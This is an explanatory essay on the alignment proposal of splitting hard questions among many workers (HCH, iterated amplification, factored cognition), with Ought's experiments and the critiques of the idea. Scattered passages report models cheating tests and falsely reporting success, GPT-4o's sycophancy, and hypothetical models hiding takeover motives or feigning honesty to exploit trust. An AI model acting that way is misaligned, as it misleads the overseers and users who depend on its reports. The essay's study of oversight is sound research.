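# Amplifying human judgement by splitting tasks among many workers: the alignment proposal and the objections to it

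## Why human judgement would need amplifying

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. One family of alignment proposals deals with questions too hard for any single person to answer well. These proposals split such a question into smaller ones, give each to a separate worker, and combine the answers into a judgement good enough to train an AI on. A worker can be a hired person or a model that has learned to answer as that person would. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the idea its two best-known forms. "Humans Consulting HCH", or HCH, is an imaginary tree of people who pass subquestions down to copies of themselves. Iterated amplification is a procedure for training a real model towards something like that ideal. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested parts of the scheme with human participants.

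### Where the training signal comes from

To train a model, developers need a way to tell how well it is doing, called the training signal. Sometimes a program can supply it. For example, a few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this an algorithmic signal.

Most useful tasks have no such program, so the model has to learn from people instead. They can demonstrate the task, for instance by labelling images or steering a robot by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them. Or they can rate the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the main model learns to maximise the predicted rating. Developers usually train chatbots with both methods. In OpenAI's description of its own process,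 reproduced in Willison (2025), a model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses and then from reward signals.

Christiano and colleagues added a third column for tasks "beyond human scale", where a person can neither do the job nor tell whether someone else has done it well. Their examples fill a small grid:

| | Automatic check | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (copy correct answers) | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
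| Reinforcement learning (maximise a reward) | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Suppose a city has two designs for a transit system and wants to know which is better. An AI could learn to imitate people's opinions of such designs, but those opinions may be far from correct, because no one person can consider the construction costs, the likely delays, the needs of every group of passengers and the effect on the landscape all at once. The AI could instead learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

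Since 2018, AI has improved greatly on the tasks in the left-hand column, but less on those in the right. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers drove much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, reviews the substitutes for such checks that researchers have tried on tasks such as dialogue and research taste, including models that judge other models' judging. It concludes that none is yet as reliable as running code and seeing whether it works. Research belongs in both columns, because a program can often check whether an experiment ran properly, but people still have to judge which experiments are worth running.

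Developers already use AI judges widely to do the rating, but these judges have known faults. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that they favour long answers, answers in certain positions and answers like their own. Pooling several reward models reduces the resulting errors but does not eliminate them. In the experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch*, off-the-shelf judges consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose, so a model that learned from them would learn to write worse.

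### Safety research as a hard case

The gap matters most to alignment researchers when the task is alignment research itself. A leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of the safety research. At the end of each round, the agents and human researchers would estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could go badly wrong even if every agent is honest.

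The argument for amplifying human judgement starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Fuzziness alone is no great obstacle. Nobody can specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily and can train a model to do the same. The difficulty lies with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and safety research has many of these. Researchers cannot give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study weaker models and artificial tests, then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

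Physicists have made bad judgements of this sort too. In the nineteenth century they widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and they gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's special relativity. That delay did little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment might lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

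Human ratings do not fix this. Suppose reviewers catch most errors in a piece of research but regularly miss one kind. Training the agent to win their approval removes the errors they catch and leaves the kind they miss, or even rewards it. Bowkis and colleagues support this with failure rates from current systems. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will fake success, but they don't measure how often a fake gets past a reviewer, because the testers knew beforehand that the tasks were impossible. That part of the case still rests on argument.

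Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI agents for work that people cannot judge unaided. The first is generalisation, which means training the agents on related tasks that people can judge and hoping the skill carries over. The second is scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI on the work itself. Splitting tasks is one of these methods, so a reader who expects generalisation to work has less reason to want it.

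### What happens when a proxy fills the gap

When developers cannot measure what they want, they measure something related, called a proxy. If a model optimises hard for the proxy, the proxy tends to become a worse measure of what they want. This is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the 2018 paper's hypothetical example, user satisfaction is easy to record and usually goes along with long-term benefit to society, but an agent that maximised it might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

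Seven years later something close to that happened. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the model became markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, beyond flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable to try because, in a line quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But the changes weakened the main reward signal. In its first statement on the episode, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

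Three days is quick, and it probably helped that flattery is easy to see once a great many people are getting it. A model that had learned to agree with a reviewer's mistaken view of a safety argument would be much harder to notice. The episode also shows that human involvement is not enough by itself. People gave all of those thumb ratings, but the ratings didn't capture what they would have thought after a week of following the advice.

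### Adding up small judgements

The proposals keep people as the source of judgement and try to improve that judgement. Nobody can assess a whole transit plan, but one worker can look for comparable construction projects and estimate their cost, another can check the capacity of a single bottleneck, and a third can list the passengers whom each design would serve badly. Someone else reads the answers and draws an overall conclusion. This step involves values as well as facts (how much risk is acceptable, how to weigh costs now against costs later), and the person applies those values while combining the answers, so nobody has to write them down as a formula. To make this practical, Christiano and colleagues let copies of the current model answer the subquestions while a person coordinates them, which is amplification. They then train the model to give the group's answer directly, which is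 distillation, and start again with the improved model. The group does not have to be efficient, because the next model can still learn from it even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one. The approach depends on the hypothesis of factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated thinking into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

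The arrangement resembles crowd work, the practice of giving small paid tasks to a large number of people over the internet. Its best-known marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk. Teaching material from the University of Sheffield describes crowd work as "micro-tasks in return for micro-payments". Lilly Irani has examined Mechanical Turk as a case of "human-as-computation", a phrase that fits HCH nearly as well. By the time of *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016), crowds were not only labelling pictures but also captioning live speech, writing and editing, and planning conferences, all of which involve combining many small contributions into something larger. In a discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one of the early experiments testing the scheme, an experimenter described the method as "collaborative crowdsourcing".

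The comparison raises problems for amplification. The Sheffield material lists poor work from people motivated only by pay, too little variety among workers, and sequence effects, where one item influences a worker's response to the next. Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that copies of a model trained only to solve the problem in front of them need no management of incentives or office politics. Checking the work is also harder in amplification. Someone who pays for image labels can check whether a sample is right, but nobody can check the top-level answer that way, or the scheme would be unnecessary.

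### From 2016 to 2026

Christiano described HCH in January 2016, in one of a series of posts on how a weak but trustworthy agent might become a stronger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the idea in detail in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He pictured people who each work for a single day and never see the whole problem, and called the result a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano's replies, printed alongside, accepted the difficulties as legitimate and said an obvious way to settle part of the dispute was to "actually run the experiment". That spring Christiano also offered prizes for objections in *Prize for probable problems*, and awarded Wei Dai $5,000 for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility (the disposition to help one's overseers understand and correct one) in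 small pieces.

In July 2018 Ought (2018) set out to learn by experiment whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions. The OpenAI paper came out that October, with results on five toy problems in which a program stood in for the human. By December Ought had two web applications, Mosaic and Relay, for studies with human participants. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that participants switched the following year from building answers piece by piece to judging other people's answers piece by piece, partly because the trees of work had grown so large. The series ended in January 2020, when Ought (2020) reported on judges who each saw one step of an argument about a film review. The method could tell some good arguments from bad, though its own experimenters called it brittle. Sceptical posts continued until 2022, mainly arguing that real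 companies full of well-meaning people are already bad at dividing up problems.

Researchers continued to pursue the idea after that round of criticism. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls task splitting a core strategy for scalable oversight and cites a 2021 project that summarised whole books section by section as an early success. It also acknowledges that tests of scalable oversight remain limited. Often a model now splits the task and a person makes the small judgements. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) turns a complex job into a tree of small choices, so that a user without expertise can pick or rank options instead of writing a full specification.

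In October 2026, a larger test by Shi, Christ and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety. In one condition, a model divided each item into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the rater. The accuracy of a three-rater vote rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%. But it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items the model got wrong when working alone, which are where an overseer is most needed. This is weaker evidence about splitting than it looks, because on the largest of the eight datasets the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and the raters were mostly reading over its work. Bowkis and colleagues, writing in May, still counted iterated amplification among the main proposals and thought it unclear whether any of them would work for safety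 research.

The scheme has several parts, and it could fail at any of them. The tree of questions determines who asks whom and how much each worker sees. Hard problems have to split into pieces that people can solve separately. The workers must be reliable in their small judgements, and the method of combining their answers must not compound their mistakes. If the tree grows to thousands of workers, it has to avoid the problems of large organisations. A single model must then learn to do what the group does, because the group is far too slow and costly to consult every time. Finally, the workers' good intentions have to carry through to the system they make up, which was the first thing Yudkowsky questioned.

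## The tree of questions

HCH starts with one person and one machine. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, calls the person Hugh. Whatever Hugh asks the machine, it returns exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the same machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. As a definition:

> HCH(Q) = what Hugh answers to Q when he can put any questions he likes to HCH.

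The questions form a tree. The original question is at the top, each subquestion leads down to another worker, and the workers at the bottom answer without asking any subquestions.

HCH can't be run because nobody can copy Hugh. Christiano valued it as a precise target. He knew of no better way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems. HCH also lets researchers ask separately whether the ideal tree would be safe and whether training copies it safely. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time, so an engineer with a day per question makes a different tree from a student with an hour.

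Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. One replaces the copies with an algorithm that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm. This is easier than predicting the output of the whole ideal tree, but the result will generally be less accurate. Another uses a reinforcement learner to search for the answer that Hugh will rate most highly, and Hugh can consult the learner while he rates. A third uses a betting market on what Hugh will say. None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learner would probably keep its full abilities within the scheme and that the other two probably would not.

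### Where the recursion stops

The definition of HCH refers to itself, and readers of the post soon asked how it could produce an answer. If Hugh hands every question to the machine unchanged, so does each copy, and no one does any work. The definition also allows wrong answers. If Hugh asks the machine for the capital of France and repeats whatever it says, "Paris" satisfies the definition, but so does "Rome", because in either case the machine's answer matches Hugh's. A commenter called cousin_it gave an example in which HCH returns a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a class of solutions when questions can go round in circles, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

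The usual remedy is to make each question smaller than the one it came from. Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated for him. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for those. The copy working on A may ask for three smaller lemmas, and so on until a copy gets one it can prove. Workers can also tell the copies below them how far the splitting has gone, and can send back replies such as "I didn't know how to make progress on this".

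Richard Kennaway, who had raised the problem of endless recursion, doubted the remedy's value. He argued that if Hugh ultimately does all the work himself, the tree only gives the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. That speed is why the tree would be useful, though, for a problem that would take one person many lifetimes. There is also reason to expect worse answers from the tree than from a long-lived Hugh, because a person who works on something for a year learns along the way, while each copy starts fresh.

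### One worker's fifteen minutes

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the work done at a single point in the tree. The worker has 15 minutes and sees a small workspace with three parts: the question, a body for subquestions and their answers, and a place for the reply.

Ought's example is "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker might first ask for 300 × 5019. This subquestion goes to someone else, who has the same kind of workspace and can ask subquestions too. The answer, 1,505,700, appears in the first worker's workspace. The first worker then asks for 50 × 5019, gets 250,950, adds both answers to 5,019 and replies with 1,761,669, which ends the job. The worker who asked for 351 × 5019 sees only this reply, not the steps behind it.

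With real people, someone has to decide what a worker does while waiting for an answer. If the clock runs during the wait, the whole tree has to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes, which defeats its purpose. If the clock stops, the worker can keep thinking and so gets more than 15 minutes. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new person once the answer arrives. The new person doesn't know what the first one was thinking, so workers need to leave notes.

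Ought also uses a budget to limit the size of the tree. A worker with 40 calls might allow up to 10 of them for one subquestion. If answering it takes 7, the worker has 33 left.

### Longer conversations and unread material

In the basic version described so far, called weak HCH, each worker sends a question and receives one reply. Strong HCH adds two abilities, both of which Ought describes in detail.

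The first is conversation, which lets a worker ask the same helper follow-up questions. A worker who hears that a railway will cost $400 million can ask whether that includes the trains. Each reply comes with a label for the helper's state at that moment, so the worker can go back to an earlier state and try a different follow-up. Real people can't return to an earlier state, so in practice a new person would read the record up to that point and answer from there.

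The second ability is using pointers, which are labels that stand for material the worker has not read and may never need to. If a tree is asked to sort a list of a million names, the first worker could not read the whole list in 15 minutes, so the question they see is only "Sort #1". Opening #1 might reveal two more labels, one for each half of the list. Without reading any names, the worker can then ask one helper to sort the first half, another to sort the second and a third to merge the results.

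Christiano and colleagues allow something similar in their 2018 paper on iterated amplification. For example, someone might ask for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person splitting the question looks at small parts of the document as needed. The researchers hope that subquestions will depend on smaller and smaller parts, down to single facts.

Pointers can also hide the question itself from workers. In what Ought calls meta-execution, a whole tree of workers decides what one worker should do next. They see that worker's question only as pointers to its words, and then to the letters in each word, which they open only when they have to. Text that would confuse or manipulate someone who read it in full might do less harm in fragments. However, each step of the original tree now requires a separate tree.

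### Two transit designs

The transit problem from the 2018 paper gives a better idea of what workers would do with a real question. Here is part of the tree, with the wording shortened:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which groups and routes does each serve well or badly?
    - How much capacity does each have, and how many people will use it?
    - How fast and how reliable is each?
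  - Which costs more in total?
    - What will each do to the landscape and to life in the city?
    - What will each cost to build?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What will each cost to maintain?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each?

In the construction branch, to use invented figures, one worker looks up comparable projects and replies that they cost about $200 million per kilometre. Another compares the designs with those projects, notices that a third of design A runs in tunnels while design B stays on the surface, and estimates $260 million per kilometre for A and $150 million for B. The worker who asked both questions reports upwards that A costs about 1.7 times as much per kilometre to build, mainly because of the tunnels. The cost worker weighs this against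 maintenance and disruption. The comparison may reach the top as a single sentence, alongside one on usefulness and one on risks, and the person there has to decide whether A's extra capacity is worth the money.

The subquestions in the example are not fully independent, because a worker can't say how this project differs from comparable ones without knowing which projects are comparable. Value judgements also arise well below the top of the tree. To weigh present costs against later ones, a worker has to ask how much the city cares about the future for its own sake, and the person at the top may never see the answer.

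Workers also repeat each other's work. In the paper's outline, a search for comparable projects appears under both construction and maintenance, so two workers, unaware of each other, would each do it. Vaniver pointed out that workers in a mathematical tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times. Ought suggests storing each answer and reusing it for identical questions.

Christiano and colleagues write out 28 questions, including the one at the top, and leave the branch on risks undivided. At 15 minutes each, the questions take seven hours of work.

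### How fast the tree grows

If every worker above the bottom asks *b* subquestions and there are *d* levels below the top, the number of workers is

> 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

If each question has three subquestions and the tree has four levels below the top, it needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 workers. At 15 minutes each, they work about 30 hours in total. If all the workers on a level can work at once, the answer could arrive after 75 minutes of working time, 15 for each of the five levels. If the questions have to be answered one at a time, it takes the full 30 hours.

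Two-thirds of these workers are on the bottom level, so adding another level roughly triples their number. The table gives the number of workers for some other trees.

| Subquestions per worker | 4 levels below the top | 6 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 127 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 121 | 1,093 | 88,573 |
| 5 | 781 | 19,531 | 12,207,031 |
| 10 | 11,111 | 1,111,111 | 11,111,111,111 |

If each worker spent 15 minutes, the largest tree would take more than 300,000 years of non-stop work. This is why HCH remains an ideal and iterated amplification uses a model in place of every worker below the first split.

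In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels in total, ten questions per worker and a day for each person. Such a tree would need 1.1 billion people, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. It isn't obvious that a billion people with one day of calculus each could do the work of one physicist, so Christiano's guess depends on whether the learning itself can be split up.

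### What a tree could compute in theory

Complexity theory gives a cleaner way to ask which problems a tree can solve. It sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer. A problem is in the class P if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

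*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. It proves that debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, can then solve any PSPACE problem if both sides play perfectly. The paper adds that amplification should be able to solve a similar range of problems, because PSPACE is also the class of problems solvable by polynomial-depth recursion.

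A small logic puzzle shows how. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and consider this claim:

> There is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes "(x or y) and (y differs from z)" true.

The top worker asks two people about the rest of the claim, one with x set to false and one with x set to true. Each of them asks two more about the values of y, and each of those asks two about z. At the bottom, 8 workers have all three values and only check the expression. It holds for three of the eight combinations. Then the answers come back up:

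- Each of the 4 workers in charge of z replies "true" if either answer from below was true. Only the one who had x and y both false replies "false".
- Each of the 2 workers in charge of y replies "true" only if both answers were true. That is the case when x is true, but not when x is false.
- The top worker needs just one "true", and has it. The claim holds.

That took 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 workers. With 50 variables it would take more than two quadrillion, but no individual's task would get much harder, because each would still fill in one value, ask two questions and combine two answers. Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a puzzle of this kind with a polynomial number of variables, so a tree of polynomial depth can solve it.

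An exponentially deep tree can do more, even without pointers. Suppose a worker wants to know what a computer has in memory cell 500 after a million steps. In a simple enough computer, this depends only on cells 499, 500 and 501 one step earlier, so the worker asks three people, one about each cell. Each question fits on one line, because even a very large number has few digits. In this way the tree can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

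Pointers remove the remaining limit, so a long enough line of workers could run any program that eventually stops. Ought notes that each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The worker sees the current symbol and has pointers to the tape on either side. After changing the symbol, the worker passes everything to the next one. The tree of questions becomes a line, because each worker asks only one question.

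### Why these results say little about alignment

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect a practical system to solve all of PSPACE. The arguments gave them hope that the strength of the models, rather than the weakness of the human signal, would limit such a scheme. The proofs assume a judge who never makes a mistake and players with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later addressed part of this problem for debate, with new protocols in which the honest side needs to simulate only polynomially many steps instead of the exponentially many required by the original result.

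A polynomial-time algorithm is also an odd model of a person. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits of time and patience. A person can solve a ten-clause logic puzzle, even if puzzles of that kind are hard in general, but cannot sort a trillion numbers, even though sorting is an easy problem in complexity theory.

A more basic objection would hold even if every worker were perfect. A computer chip consists of very simple parts. One common part outputs "yes" unless both of its inputs are "yes". Anyone can follow that rule, so a large enough group of people, each following it and passing the result along, could run any program, including an AI system with goals that every one of them would hate. Being kind and careful wouldn't help them prevent this, because none of them could tell what the program was doing.

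The line of people running a Turing machine has this problem. The proofs show that some set of instructions would let the tree solve a given problem, but not that it would be safe for the workers to follow them. The hope for HCH was that its conclusions would come from human reasoning, with people understanding the questions and applying their own values to the answers. The constructions in the proofs get their power by leaving all of that out. The proofs still have some use as a minimum test, because if even perfect workers could solve only easy problems in this format, there would be no point in asking whether it was safe.

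### Does the tree know what the program knows?

A group of people simulating a computer chip could produce an excellent chess move but might be unable to explain why it was good, even though the reasons were in some sense inside the program they were running. Christiano wanted a tree that could not be ignorant in this way, and he tried to define that property in *Towards formalizing universality*.

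The definition compares a question-answering system, A, such as the tree, with a simpler computation, C, such as a model that the tree is supposed to oversee. A is universal if it is better informed than any such C. Roughly, once an onlooker has heard A's answer to a question, learning what C "believes" about it should give the onlooker no reason to change their mind. A program does not come with a list of its beliefs, so someone has to ascribe them by looking at what it does, which is why Christiano calls the property *ascription universality*. The definition is limited to simpler computations because no tree could be expected to be better informed than a computation far larger than itself.

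Suppose a model recommends design B for the city's transit system because it has inferred that the ground under design A is unstable. If the tree also approves B, but only because B is cheaper, the tree is still not universal, because it lacks information the model used. That does no harm in this case. But the model could instead recommend B because B's control system would be easy for it to take over later, and a tree that compared only costs would still approve B.

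Workers can check whether the model's past statements turned out to be true, which is good evidence for many programs. But a model that tells the truth now in order to exploit people's trust later would pass this check. To be better informed than that model, the workers in the tree must collectively know why it has been telling the truth.

If the tree did have the property, it would make a good overseer. Suppose the model has to choose between two actions, and training rewards it for choosing the one the tree rates higher. Any information the model has about a trick in its plan would also be available to the tree, which could then rate the plan lower, so the model would gain no reward by hiding its reasons.

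One weakness of the definition is that "better informed" depends on who is judging. An onlooker who knows little chemistry might expect the tree to understand a model's plan for a new chemical plant, when a chemist would see that it did not. Christiano expected the right definition to depend on its intended use. He also thought that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, and nobody has proved that it is. For HCH to be universal, people with a few minutes each would have to break down reasoning that none of them could follow as a whole, and together understand it well enough to notice its flaws.

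## Can hard problems be split into small independent pieces?

A tree of workers can follow reasoning that none of them could follow alone only if that reasoning can be split into pieces small enough for one person. The factored cognition hypothesis, as Ought's experimenters stated it, is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are self-contained, understandable and easier than the original. A cognitive task is one that produces information, such as solving a mathematics problem or summarising a story. Physical work can clearly be divided, since one team can build a car's engine while another designs its steering.

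The demanding requirement is that each subtask be self-contained, meaning that someone could solve it without knowing anything about the task it came from. For example, someone working on a piece of a hard physics problem need not have seen the problem or even know that it concerns physics. Real teams hardly ever work like this, because everyone on them usually knows what the project is. Whoever writes a self-contained subquestion has to include everything relevant, and so has to know what is relevant before seeing the answer.

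Some questions can be split into small independent pieces. A defender of HCH gave the example of deciding where to buy a house, with hundreds of possible cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each and dozens of features to check in each neighbourhood. One copy of the buyer could look into the safety of a single neighbourhood and another its prices. Other copies would use these reports to assess each neighbourhood, then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of the scheme, replied that this assumes that problems can be split. House-hunting suits the method unusually well, because a worker can find out how safe one neighbourhood is without knowing the rents in another city.

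The pieces have to be short because developers can record thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. The hypothesis therefore concerns ability more than safety. If a tree of short tasks can't perform as well as AI systems trained in other ways, developers will have a strong incentive to use those systems instead.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

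From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and working code. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of the work, took over the notes and code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

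The experimenters expected one of their players, working alone, to solve each problem in 20 to 90 minutes. In total, 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

Each problem received only a small share of those hours. In an earlier count, made when 98 people had signed up, Ought recorded 281 turns on 40 problems, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Many problems therefore received no more time than a single player might have needed, and only 25 had chains of more than five people.

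The relays had mixed results. On "Prize Strings", players built quickly on earlier work and had the right answer within three turns. Seven people made real progress on "Empty Chairs" but did not finish it. After 13 turns, the answer to "A Scoop of Blancmange" was off by 0.00000001, so the problem still counted as unsolved. The longest chain, on "Pandigital Step Numbers", involved 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. Its code recorded the digits in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The bug was still there after the last player's turn.

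One volunteer later explained that a bug like that could survive because finding it usually requires understanding both the problem and the code, and on some problems the volunteer needed the full ten minutes just to read what earlier players had left. That could be a ten-page document with no clear next step. Work went best when someone had already separated out a piece that made sense by itself. For instance, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

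Players found some remedies themselves. They marked notes with brackets and strikethrough to show what later players could skip, and on one messy problem they spent whole turns tidying up. Ought also recommended writing tests for each subproblem, which might have caught the bug in the 41-player chain. Most people took several turns to learn that preparing the next player's turn helped the group more than pushing ahead with the problem.

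### Two accounts of the same result

The experimenters concluded from the score only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than the usual way of working. They drew no stronger conclusion because they had not timed the same people working alone on the same problems, and some volunteers might have failed at these puzzles even with unlimited time. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said later that he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

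Wentworth gave a much harsher account in a 2022 post, which he called a rant that reflected his intuitions, not his considered view. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a real company should expect this.

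Wentworth's account doesn't quite fit the record. He gave the length of a turn as five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure. He also said that progress was mostly not cumulative, and "Prize Strings" is a documented exception. He recalled hearing about the "then-upcoming" Ought experiment in the summer of 2019 and predicting it would fail, but the relay had ended the previous November. Still, he was right about the main point, that most of the relays failed.

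Some supporters of amplification had expected this. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that ten-minute turns seemed "near-impossible" for one of the harder problems. He predicted that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than he would be alone, and would need over 250 hours of work from 1,500 players. He said he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, but suspected that the fifth player might just work out the answer, ignore the first four and leave instructions for the rest. That is close to what Wentworth heard had happened. Since both a critic and a defender of amplification could have predicted the result, it does little to settle their disagreement.

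A relay also isn't a tree. Ought writes a three-turn relay as

> f(x, n = 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

Each H is one person's turn. The person receives the problem *x*, the number of turns remaining and the work so far, which for the first player is only the starting text "init". Every player therefore sees the original problem and a record that tends to grow. A worker in a tree sees one small question and no history, so they would never receive a ten-page document. But someone has to write that question near the start, when the group understands the problem least. Relay players were free to prepare self-contained pieces for each other, and the results suggest that they found this hard.

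### Reading tests on a tree

Ought's Mosaic software did require work to be organised as a tree. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with it, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds at each point in the tree.

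A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long. The sessions were too short for most of the trees to finish, so the group answered only a few of the questions it tried. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

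The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought began to favour limits on how much each person could read and write, for example 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants who knew the full background and could answer a subquestion directly. Oracles took the branches that everyone expected to split easily, which left more time for the doubtful ones. This saved a lot of work, but a finished tree was no longer evidence that people could have done every part of it in small pieces.

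Splitting works well when someone already knows a procedure for the task. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a simple mathematical language that can express any computation. The program saved each human step and reused it whenever the same situation recurred. After Elkins had worked through two small examples, it could evaluate every later expression without help. Questions about an SAT passage come with no such procedure, so people have to work out how to split each question while they are answering it.

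In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of answers. Judging an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and if a person or model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small steps. In the new set-up, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read all of it offered different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. Before choosing, the judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the text.

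Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played. Participants invented tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the style of music reviews. The trees also grew large here. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without producing a verdict. To finish, the experts had to agree on a single branch to argue about and concede the others. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

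### Splitting work among paid strangers

Researchers who study crowd work had already tried to divide complex jobs among people who never meet. In *CrowdForge* (2011), Aniket Kittur and colleagues had one worker split a job, others do the parts, and others merge the results. To write an encyclopaedia article, one person drafted an outline, several collected facts for each heading, and another turned those facts into a paragraph. Readers rated these articles higher than ones individual workers wrote, and about as high as Simple English Wikipedia entries. An encyclopaedia article is well suited to splitting, because a paragraph on a city's history doesn't depend much on the one about its food.

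Turkomatic (2012), by Anand Kulkarni and colleagues, is closer to HCH because the workers do the splitting. Each worker either solves a task or divides it into smaller tasks for other people. The crowds had only partial success planning their work without help, and quality improved substantially when the person who requested the work corrected the plan. But in a tree that is supposed to exceed its user's judgement, the user may not be able to see what needs correcting.

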